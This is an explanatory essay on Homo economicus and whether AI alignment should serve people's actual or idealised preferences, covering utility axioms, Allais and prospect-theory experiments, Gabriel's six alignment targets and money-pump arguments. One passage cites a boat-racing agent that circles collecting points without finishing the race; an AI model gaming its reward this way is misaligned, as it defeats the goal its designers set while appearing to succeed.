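# Homo economicus and the choice between actual and idealised humans as the target of AI alignment

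## What is Homo economicus, and where does it enter AI alignment?

Homo economicus, or economic man, is a model of a person as an agent with consistent preferences who always chooses what best satisfies them. Older versions also assume that the person is self-interested. Economists use the model to predict how people will respond to prices, wages and risks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems conform to what people want or value, have adopted much of the model and its mathematics.

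Real people fit the model of Homo economicus badly. They contradict themselves, lack information and change their minds, so anyone who builds an AI to serve them has to choose its alignment target, meaning what exactly it should serve. One option is a person's actual preferences, which are what she now chooses, says she wants or endorses, including any errors and conflicts. Another is her idealised preferences, which are the ones she would have after some specified correction, such as more information or more time to think. The choice is hard partly because "economic man" and "idealised" have both meant different things at different times.

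### From Mill's abstraction to the modern agent

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill described economic man before the term existed, in an 1836 essay later reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844). On his account, political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will obtain it. Mill included two other motives, dislike of labour and the desire for costly pleasures now, because they constantly work against the desire for wealth. He deliberately left out the rest, and remarked that no political economist had ever been so absurd as to think people were really like this. He compared this simplification to geometry, which reasons about lines that have length but no breadth.

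In the same essay, Mill separated science, which deals in facts, from art, which deals in precepts, a distinction that matters for alignment. "The language of science is, This is, or, This is not", he wrote, while the language of art is "Do this; Avoid that." He put political economy among the sciences. He used his wealth-seeker to work out what tends to happen when people pursue wealth, and was not recommending that anyone live that way.

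The terms "economic man" and *homo economicus* came from critics. In an 1874 review, the American economist Francis Amasa Walker wrote of the "economic man" and complained mildly that Mill did not keep to his own definition. Four years later Claudio Jannet, a French Catholic economist and a much harsher critic, used *homo economicus* for a creature that, like Rousseau's natural man, had never existed. Some of this criticism was misdirected, as Persky (1995) points out in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*. Early critics attacked a figure who cared only for money, whereas Mill's also wanted leisure, luxury and sexual relations.

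Towards the end of the nineteenth century, mathematically minded economists reclaimed Homo economicus. Francis Edgeworth modelled him as maximising a function of several variables. Vilfredo Pareto and Maffeo Pantaleoni, the Italian economist who first used the Latin name approvingly, disagreed about whether he was real. Pantaleoni thought such people existed or soon would, because natural selection would eliminate everyone else. Pareto told him that no such being existed in nature, and wanted pure economics to stop discussing motives. *Abstraction and Idealization of Homo Economicus* (Hernández Cervantes, 2023) describes the concept's development from Adam Smith onwards as a move from abstraction towards idealisation. An abstraction leaves features out, while an idealisation simplifies and exaggerates those that remain, as when a physicist treats a smooth surface as frictionless.

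### What consistency requires

The modern version of Homo economicus rests on a theorem about gambles. The ideas behind it go back to a puzzle that Naudé (2023) retells in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The average payout is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds one dollar to it, yet nobody would pay much to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people care about the good that money does them, called its utility, rather than the money itself. If utility rises with the logarithm of the prize, the gamble is worth four dollars in hand.

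In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked what conditions someone's preferences must meet for a number like this to exist. They considered preferences over lotteries, in which each outcome has a probability. Their theorem, as usually stated today, requires four conditions, called the consistency axioms.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good. "I cannot compare these" is not an available answer.
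- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C, at the right odds, is exactly as good to her as B. Nothing is so wonderful or so terrible that odds cease to matter.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C may be. What two gambles have in common makes no difference to the choice between them.

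An example shows how the conditions produce numbers. Suppose a traveller likes the seaside best, the mountains next and staying at home least. Give the seaside a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity there is some chance of the seaside, with home as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as the mountains for certain. Say it is 70 per cent; then the mountains get 0.7. Now offer her a ticket with an even chance of the mountains or home. Independence lets us swap the mountains for their equivalent gamble, which turns the ticket into a 35 per cent chance of the seaside. She must therefore prefer a ticket with a 40 per cent chance of the seaside and 60 per cent of home. The same swap works for every lottery, so she ranks all of them by their expected utility, the sum

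EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ),

where each p is the probability of an outcome x and u(x) is its utility. The rule u that assigns the numbers is her utility function. Naudé states the result with completeness, transitivity and continuity only. On their own those conditions yield at best a number for each lottery. It takes independence to make that number an average over the outcomes.

If a person's preferences meet the axioms, then by the theorem a utility function represents them, and she chooses as if she were maximising its expected value. The theorem does not show that anyone's preferences do meet the axioms, and experiments on human choice have found regular departures from them. Nor does it show that people ought to meet them. That claim needs a further argument, for instance that inconsistency makes people lose something they care about. Under Mill's distinction between science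 and art, the theorem is science, while "be consistent" is a precept and so belongs to art.

The axioms also don't specify a person's goals. A nurse who gives away half her salary can satisfy all of them, and so can a miser or a torturer. Hudík (2015), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, goes further and argues that selfishness was never the core of the model. He writes that the standard version is "reticent about the motives of behaviour", and argues that critics who call economic man selfish are attacking a straw man.

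The Homo economicus model leaves out people's motives, so economists infer what people want from what they choose. Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson introduced this idea, called revealed preference. It spares economists from having to study people's thoughts directly, but it assumes that people choose what they prefer. If a man takes cake instead of fruit because he was distracted, or despite having sworn off cake that morning, his choice reveals something other than a preference for cake.

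### One model in two roles

Alignment researchers use this model to describe the people whom an AI serves. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 definition of the technique as "extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". A reward function here scores states or actions, much as a utility function scores outcomes. By assuming that the behaviour is optimal, the technique treats the person as economic man, who pursues his goals successfully. Ng and Russell recognised that, even under this assumption, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including the useless one that gives every outcome the same score.

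The model also serves as a design for the AI itself. Parkes and Wellman (2015) write in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that "AI researchers aim to construct a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent that economists had only imagined. Naudé finds utility functions throughout computer science under other names, including value functions, objective functions, reward functions and, with the sign reversed, loss functions. He suspects that AI systems may resemble Homo economicus more closely than humans do, though he adds that machines also fall short of the ideal because their information and computing power are limited.

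The two roles are easy to confuse, and confusing them does some damage. An engineer may have good reasons to want a machine that pursues its goals consistently, but those reasons do not support the idea that the person it works for has a consistent set of goals. Yet a machine designed to use a utility function needs one, and if its user's preferences do not amount to a utility function, somebody has to construct one from them. Much of the pressure to idealise people comes from this mismatch.

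The Homo economicus model barely distinguishes people from machines, as a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's forecasts were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper to make and run. He wanted to ask what happens once someone redesigns the mind inside the box. Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, found it odd that economists were accused of assuming too much humanity, since the usual complaint is the opposite. By default, he explained, economists assume that people are identical and risk-neutral, live forever, have selfish, material and stable desires, know everything, make no mental mistakes and enforce every deal perfectly. To a first approximation, such agents could be either humans or AIs. For AIs he would add a few details, such as the ability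 to copy themselves, run at different speeds or show others the inside of their minds as proof of honesty.

His list qualifies Hudík's defence somewhat, because even if the theory may not need selfishness, a working economist still names it among the ordinary starting assumptions. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether genuinely selfish creatures could sustain an economy. Yudkowsky expected collapse or vastly greater spending on policing, while Hanson expected only somewhat more spending, and neither had measurements. On their main dispute, Hanson has a fair point about method, since every tractable model leaves things out and the question is which omissions mislead. What the traders are may not matter for predicting trade, but for alignment the omission is serious, because a description that fits a person and a machine equally well contains nothing about why the person's ends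 deserve service, or which of them do.

### What an AI could align with

Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, sorts the candidate targets of alignment into six: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. These can call for different actions even in small matters. Suppose a woman tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight home. Her instruction, taken literally, gets her thirty hours of travel with three changes. Her intention was a cheap flight that she could bear. Her revealed preference is for the better seat, which she always ends up paying for. Her informed preference is the train, which she would choose if she knew about tomorrow's strike. It might be in her interests to sleep first and travel in the morning. Moral values would rule out the cheapest fare if it depended on somebody else's discount code.

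An AI aligned with instructions may follow them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and it did. In Gabriel's modern example, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Aligning AI with its user's intentions avoids this problem if the AI understands enough about language and culture to grasp them. But intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and a fast system may have to act in situations where its user has formed no intention.

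Gabriel raises further objections to revealed preferences. People's behaviour in ordinary life is little guide to what they would prefer in an emergency. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them spiteful. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less than they otherwise would. An AI that took such preferences at face value would help to keep these people deprived.

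Informed preferences are those a person would have if she were rational and informed. Using them avoids many errors, but an observer cannot read them directly from behaviour and must first apply some corrective filter to it. Aligning AI with people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, could protect them from harming themselves. People widely agree on the core interests (health, security, education, company) but less on the rest. However, it may be in someone's interest to steal, and interests alone do not settle how to trade one person's good against another's. Gabriel therefore turns to values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. This raises the question of whose values to use and who has the right to choose them. He looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse, rather than trying to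 find the true morality and install it.

The choice between actual and idealised people arises in the middle of this list. An AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences takes her roughly as she is, while one that follows her informed preferences takes her as she would be after correction. An AI aligned with interests or values may not rely on her preferences at all.

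### Three meanings of "idealised"

Writers who say that an AI should serve an idealised person can have quite different corrections in mind. One is to make her preferences consistent, so that they obey the axioms. This is a weaker requirement than it may seem, and it leaves open which preferences she should end up with. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent, but each reversal puts a different drink on top, and the axioms don't favour any of the three resulting rankings. Making her preferences consistent also doesn't correct her factual mistakes, such as a false belief about which mushrooms are safe to eat.

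Another correction is to make her informed and reflective, so that she learns the relevant facts, works out the consequences and considers whether she still wants the same things. Gabriel's informed preferences involve this correction. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better, mostly does too. This correction can conflict with the demand for consistency. Someone who ranks two careers by salary may learn so much about both that she no longer knows how to compare them, which leaves her preferences better informed but less complete.

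A third kind of idealiser wants to make people morally better, for example less cruel or more concerned for strangers. Information and logic do not guarantee this. Gabriel, following David Hume, notes that someone can be fully informed and skilled at choosing means while pursuing any end, including harm to themselves or others. A poisoner is more dangerous if he knows all about toxins and reasons consistently. Kant, Derek Parfit and others have held that reason can also condemn an end as worthless, such as spending a life counting blades of grass. If they are right, enough reflection might bring about some moral improvement. But philosophers disagree about whether reason can do this, and those who think it can disagree about which ends it would pick out.

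An argument for one of these corrections therefore does not necessarily support another. If a woman misreads a timetable, an AI has reason to serve the preference she would have had if she had read it correctly. Her mistake is no reason to make her other preferences more consistent, and still less to make her kinder. Cruel wishes may justify limits on what an AI will do for anyone, but those limits are justified by the need to protect other people, whether or not a cruel man would want something else if he were properly informed.

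## How far do real people depart from the model?

Any proposal to correct people's preferences assumes that they need correcting. Economists and psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, often with pairs of questions that a consistent person must answer in matching ways. How well people fit Homo economicus depends heavily on the test. At least half the respondents break the consistency axioms on some questions designed to catch inconsistency. People come much closer to the model when they spend a fixed budget at changing prices. In other experiments people give money away or refuse it out of resentment, but this conflicts only with the older, selfish version of economic man.

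### Choices between gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two questions, with prizes of hundreds of millions of old francs, to show that people do not maximise expected utility. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller prizes in their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. They put it to 72 people as a hypothetical choice in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

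The first question offered a choice between 2,400 pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Of the respondents, 82 per cent chose the certain 2,400. The second question offered a choice between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, with nothing otherwise, and 83 per cent chose the gamble on 2,500.

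No utility function can produce both of these answers. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Someone who takes the certain money in the first question must have

u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400),

and subtracting 0.66u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500).

But the usual answer to the second question implies

0.33u(2500) > 0.34u(2400),

which is the exact reverse. It makes no difference how much the person fears risk, or whether she means to give her winnings to charity. The second question is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so anyone whose preferences obey independence would answer both in the same way.

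Kahneman and Tversky also changed people's choices by changing only how they described the options. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds, then choosing between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another group imagined receiving 2,000, then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same final outcomes, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84 per cent of the first group chose certainty and only 31 per cent of the second. In 1981 they reported a similar result for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described programmes to fight the disease by the lives saved, 72 per cent of respondents preferred to save 200 people for certain. When they described them by the deaths, 22 per cent chose the same programme. Each person saw only one description, so these experiments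 show that wording shifts a group's choices, but not which individuals would have contradicted themselves.

To explain such results, Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give extra weight to certainty and to small probabilities. In the largest direct replication, *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They replicated the original result for 94 per cent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions. However, most effects were smaller than in 1979, and the least reliable was the tendency to avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses.

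Expected utility theory could account for about 44 per cent of the choices that Ruggeri and colleagues compared, and prospect theory for 91 per cent. The comparison favours prospect theory, which fits every pattern that expected utility theory fits and so could not have scored lower. Age, sex, income and education did not consistently predict how people chose, but individuals did vary, and hardly anyone matches the average picture of an irrational person in every respect. The most common number of choices per person that only prospect theory could explain was five, and it was two in another large replication, whose participants were mostly poor with numbers.

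### Is the Allais result robust?

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". People were more likely to produce the classic pattern when the prizes were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top one (2,400 and 2,500, for example), and when the experimenter stated each option as a list of probabilities instead of breaking it into stages.

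| Participants | Top prize (2010 US dollars) | Real or hypothetical | Answers consistent with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky's respondents | 751 | Hypothetical | 41% |
| Dutch adults | 5.65 million | Hypothetical | 51% |
| Dutch adults | 28 | Hypothetical | 79% |
| Dutch adults | 28 | Real | 74% |
| Students in a laboratory | 28 | Real | 92% |

A pair of Allais questions has four possible patterns of answers, two of which fit expected utility, so people who answered by tossing coins would appear consistent half the time. A score of 51 per cent is therefore barely better than chance, while 92 per cent is far better. Among the Dutch adults, paying real money did not make answers more consistent, but reducing the prize from millions to a few dollars made them much more so.

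When experimenters gave the gamble's best and worst outcomes equal or nearly equal probabilities, however, many people made the opposite error, taking the risk in the first question and the safer option in the second. In one such experiment with 155 people, 56 per cent gave this reversed pattern, 3 per cent gave Allais's and only 41 per cent were consistent. Expected utility forbids both patterns, so Blavatskyy and colleagues undermine the idea that people always err in Allais's direction, but they do not show that people obey the axioms. In a companion study, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) examined the other famous violation of independence, in which people change their choice after both chances of winning shrink in the same proportion. Across 14,909 observations, the effect again depended systematically on the experimental design.

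*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) found that departures from expected utility rose with the stakes among 955 students in Nairobi, where large prizes were affordable. Some economists expect the opposite, that people become consistent once enough money is at stake. The top prize was 500 Kenyan shillings (about four dollars) in the low-stakes version and 50,000 in the high-stakes version, or four to five months' income for a typical participant. Students playing for real money answered only one of the two Allais questions, so that a second question could not make the first one's certain prize less certain, and the researchers compared the groups. Choices over hypothetical large prizes also predicted choices over real large prizes better than choices over real small prizes did.

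This result helps to explain why people score well in laboratory experiments with small prizes. Few people would accept a lower expected payoff to be sure of winning a few dollars, so these experiments hardly test the desire for certainty that Allais had in mind. He deliberately chose enormous sums for that reason. Consistent choices over small sums are therefore weak evidence that people would choose consistently when a house or a pension is at stake.

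### Prices, possessions and delays

People can also contradict themselves when they state a preference in two ways. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people offered a pair of gambles often choose one but put a higher price on the other. Each pair contained a safer gamble with a good chance of a modest prize and a long shot with a bigger prize. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer gamble over it. If a person chooses the safer gamble but would sell it for less than the long shot, her choices and her prices cannot both express one stable ranking.

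In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott describe experiments on preference reversals "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". One pair of gambles offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 4 dollars (otherwise losing 1), or an 11 in 36 chance of winning 16 dollars (otherwise losing 1.50). The two have almost the same average payout, about 3.85 dollars. Grether and Plott used real money, removed incentives to bargain, and considered whether participants distrusted psychologists, but the reversals persisted. People who chose the safer gamble nevertheless put a higher price on the other one 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent of the time with them, although later economists have questioned whether that comparison shows that money made reversals more common.

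People also appear to value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, published in 1990, half of a group of 44 Cornell students received a coffee mug and the other half could offer to buy one. Because the experimenters assigned the mugs at random, about half of them should have changed hands. In each of four rounds of trading, between one and four of the 22 mugs did. The median owner wanted 5.25 dollars to part with a mug, while the median buyer would pay 2.75 or less. Economists call this gap the endowment effect. In the standard model, a mug's value does not depend on who holds it, apart from the trivial amount it adds to the owner's wealth. The interpretation of the effect is disputed. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler showed in 2005 that the gap can vanish when participants have practised the pricing procedure and answer anonymously, which suggests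 that some of it comes from misunderstanding the task.

The four axioms in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concern lotteries and do not cover time. Economists usually add the assumption that people who make a plan will still want to follow it later, unless they learn something new. Present bias, an extra preference for rewards available immediately, breaks this assumption. A saver might value a reward today in full but multiply all later rewards by 0.7, however long the delay. If she is offered 100 today or 110 in a month, she compares 100 with 77 and takes the money now. If she is offered 100 in twelve months or 110 in thirteen, she compares 70 with 77 and prefers to wait. When the year has passed, she will want the 100 after all, although only the date has changed and her preferences on any single day are consistent.

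It is harder to say how many people resemble this saver. Thaler asked students in 1981 how much money they would need later to match 15 dollars now. Their median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. These answers imply annual interest rates of about 345, 120 and 19 per cent, so the students were more impatient over short delays than long ones. But the questions were hypothetical, and people can borrow or save real money, so the payment dates they choose are a poor guide to when they want to consume.

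Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger avoided part of this difficulty in *Working over Time* (2015) by asking participants to schedule tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, and letting them revise the schedule when the work came due. The estimated multiplier was about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for work, both of which imply much milder present bias than the saver's 0.7. She changes her mind only if the multiplier is below about 0.91, so she would still take the 100 at 0.89 but would wait for the 110 at 0.97. In a 2021 review of 220 estimates, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer also found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely and there was some sign that researchers selectively report larger effects.

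### Refusing money and giving it away

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own money will accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knows this will offer as little as possible. Students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

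Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game and similar ones in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, for *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders almost always accepted low offers, so they look selfish compared with students. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders sometimes rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood required more cooperation with people outside the family. No society behaved as the selfish model predicts, and no single alternative described them all. In a 2006 follow-up with 1,762 adults from fifteen populations, Henrich and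 colleagues found some willingness to pay to punish unequal offers in every population, but the amount varied widely.

None of this need be inconsistent. A responder who rejects a fifth of the money may prefer that both players get nothing rather than accept an insultingly unequal split. If she always ranks divisions that way, a utility function can represent her preferences, provided that it includes what the other player gets. James Andreoni and John Miller tested this idea in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), whose title refers to a condition for consistent purchases. They gave 176 students tokens to divide with another person, and varied how much a token was worth to the student and to the other person. Only about a quarter of the students were selfish, yet more than 98 per cent chose exactly or very nearly as though they were maximising some utility function. They gave less when giving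 became more expensive, much as shoppers buy less when a price rises.

An economist who uses the modern model can therefore account for nearly everything Henrich and colleagues found by changing what enters the utility function. She cannot do this with the Allais answers, because no utility function over outcomes produces them. Since a utility function can include generosity, generosity is not evidence of a mistake for an AI to correct.

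### The model as an approximation

Defenders of Homo economicus have long replied that a useful model need not describe how people think. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player. An observer can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he plays *as if* he were solving equations, even though he is not. On this view, a few odd answers in laboratory experiments matter little if the model correctly predicts that a higher price reduces sales.

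Boitani (2026), in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics*, rejects this defence on its own terms. He argues that policies have different effects if people are not rational egoists, and that incentives aimed at selfish people can drive out everybody else's public spirit. This objection is serious for a government designing fines or bonuses, but it mostly concerns the assumption of selfishness. Economists could meet much of it by modelling people as consistent but with generous preferences.

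The as-if defence is also weak when the question is what one particular person wants. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that sales would fall as prices rose even if buyers chose at random among the things they could afford, because a higher price leaves them able to afford less. So a prediction about a market can be correct even if individual buyers behave very erratically. An assistant trying to serve one customer cannot rely on errors cancelling out as they can across a million customers.

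A stronger defence is that people learn. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports-card show one of two similarly valued collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item didn't make people value it more, about half should have swapped. Nearly half of the professional dealers did, compared with fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors. Traders do better on the Allais questions too. In one experiment reanalysed by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 30 per cent of 54 professional traders still broke the axioms, compared with 53 per cent of 30 students. Experience may explain these differences, although consistent people may also be more likely to take up trading and stay in business.

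Experience in markets can make people's choices more consistent. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had participants price gambles in repeated auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth the typical excess of reversals in one direction had disappeared. Collins and James (2015) note that Grether and Plott's earlier variations had not achieved this. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren exposed people who gave inconsistent answers to arbitrage, in which someone profits by trading against the inconsistency. In figures collected by Blavatskyy and colleagues, the share of consistent Allais answers rose from 26 to 48 per cent after real arbitrage, and from 33 to 54 per cent when participants only heard about the arbitrage, so losing money may have mattered less than having the inconsistency explained. In both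 cases, roughly half the answers remained inconsistent. Most decisions about careers, friends or medical treatment come up too rarely for this kind of training, and nobody profits by correcting them.

The best evidence for the model comes from budget experiments. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide money between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Each person made 25 decisions at different rates of exchange between the accounts. A person contradicts herself if she chooses division A when she could have had B, and later chooses B when A was available for less. The researchers scored each person by how far they would have to shrink her budgets to remove all such contradictions. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the average was 0.88, a reduction of 12 per cent. People with higher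 scores tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for income and education.

An average of 0.88 means that most people's choices were fairly orderly. This is compatible with the poor results on Allais's questions because the budget test is easier to pass. It requires only that some stable ranking of the bundles could explain a person's choices, not that the ranking obey independence. Someone who always pays extra for certainty by the same rule has orderly preferences that no expected-utility function can represent. That person could score a perfect 1 in the Dutch experiment and still give Allais's answers every time.

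## Are inconsistent preferences mistakes or part of what people value?

An AI that corrects a person's inconsistent choices gives her more of what she wants if those choices are mistakes, but replaces her goals with someone else's if they express something she cares about. Phil Goetz raised this problem for AI designers in a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, *Human errors, human values*. He asked for a general procedure for telling values from errors, and thought it pointless to design AI around human values without one. One of his examples is that many people want criminals to suffer even if a painless method would prevent as much crime at lower cost. Most of his readers had called this desire an error, because it presumably evolved to reduce crime and there are now better ways to do that. But sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, and hardly anyone would call it an error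 merely because there are more efficient ways to reproduce.

Consistency seems a more promising test, since it does not depend on where a desire came from. Some philosophers argue that people with inconsistent preferences defeat their own purposes, but this argument rules out less than it appears to. Experimenters have taken a more direct approach, showing people their conflicting choices and asking what they want to change. People readily correct some inconsistencies and stand by others, and several of those they keep have respectable defenders.

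### The money pump

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave an early version in 1955. A department head offers a Mr S. three jobs: full professor at 5,000 dollars, associate professor at 5,500 and assistant professor at 6,000. Mr S. prefers full professor to associate because he thinks the higher rank is worth 500 dollars, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the difference in rank is not worth 1,000 dollars to him. The head can charge him a small fee for each swap to a job he prefers, and after three swaps Mr S. is back in the job he started with and has less money.

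1. Mr S. holds the assistant post. He pays 25 dollars to exchange it for the associate post, which he prefers.
2. He pays another 25 dollars to exchange the associate post for the full professorship.
3. He pays a further 25 dollars to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post.

Mr S. now has the job he started with and 75 dollars less, and he is willing to repeat the same trades. By his own standards, he would have done better to keep the assistant post and his money.

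The argument assumes that he considers each offer by itself. If he knows all three are coming, he can predict that he would accept the last one, so buying the full professorship would mean ending up as an assistant. He prefers to be an associate, so he makes the first exchange and declines the next. He has paid 25 dollars for a job he likes better than the one he had, and nobody has exploited him.

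A cleverer department head can still get money out of Mr S., using a trick Johan Gustafsson describes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Today the head offers him the full professorship for 25 dollars. If he declines, he can have the associate post tomorrow for nothing. If he declines that too, on the third day he can choose either the full professorship or the assistant post, again for nothing. Mr S. reasons backwards. On the third day he would choose the assistant post, so on the second day he would take the associate post. That means he is choosing today between associate and full professor. This foresight leads him to pay the 25 dollars, although he could have had the full professorship free by waiting until the third day.

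Mr S. could avoid this by resolving at the start to wait for the free professorship and then sticking to the plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. But on the third day he would have to turn down the job he prefers at that moment. More simply, he could stop dealing with the department head. Few people meet a trader who knows their preferences well enough to design such offers, and most would notice after one round of trades. The risk of exploitation gives Mr S. a reason to be careful about trades, and an assistant that handled his correspondence could be careful for him without changing what he thinks about rank and pay.

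A similar argument applies to people who give Allais's answers. Suppose a first draw gives such a person a 34 per cent chance of getting to choose between 2,400 pounds for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of 2,500. Whichever she prefers at that point conflicts with one of her two answers to the earlier questions about these sums, so a trader could charge her to switch before the draw and charge her again to switch back. Mark Machina replied in 1989 that she need not treat the later choice as a fresh one, because the risks she has already run may still matter to her. Defenders of independence think that what might have happened is irrelevant once it can no longer happen, but the money-pump argument assumes this disputed claim without supporting it.

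Incomplete preferences are harder still to exploit. Suppose a woman cannot rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. She has an orchestra job at 40,000 pounds. If she swaps it for a legal job, then swaps that for an orchestra job at 39,000, she ends up worse off, although neither swap went against her preferences. She can prevent this by following a rule proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may still take the legal job, but she must then refuse the orchestra job at 39,000. Unlike Mr S. on the third day, she never has to act against a preference to follow her rule. However, an observer who inferred her preferences from her choices would wrongly conclude that she prefers the legal job to the lower-paid orchestra job.

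Even when a money pump works, it is not obvious what Mr S. should do about it. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, points out that each swap was an improvement according to his own preferences, and worth paying for. Anyone who calls the 75 dollars a loss trusts his preference for money and ignores the three preferences that led him to spend it. Grace gives the example of someone who is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. By trading through apples, she can treat one dollar as equal to two, and by repeating the trade, almost any amount as equal to any other. Grace asks why, if this person is implicitly indifferent between all these things, she has more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

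Grace leaves the question open. She notes that slightly incoherent people do not consider themselves indifferent between everything, and that people seem to her to become more coherent over time. One plausible answer is that people hold some preferences more firmly than others. Hardly anyone would give up preferring two dollars to one to keep a way of pricing apples that conflicts with it. If that is right, a coherence argument has force for someone only when they would rather give up the inconsistent pattern than the preference it conflicts with, and experimenters can ask them which they would give up.

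### What people do when they see the conflict

The statistician Leonard Savage built the independence axiom into his theory of rational choice, but gave answers that broke it when Allais questioned him in Paris in 1952. After thinking about it, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same by putting Allais's questions to 29 people as hypothetical choices. Each person then read an argument against the answers they had given. Few changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. Participants judged particular answers rather than the axiom as a general rule, so the study doesn't show how many gave up the axiom itself.

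Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. At first 60 people broke the axiom, and 32 of them (53 per cent) obeyed it after reading the argument for doing so. But of the 87 who had obeyed it at first, 33 (38 per cent) switched to breaking it after reading the opposing argument, so violations rose from 60 to 61. If participants had simply wanted to please the experimenters, they should have yielded to both arguments at about the same rate. They did not, but they may still have felt some pressure from reading an economist's case against their own answer.

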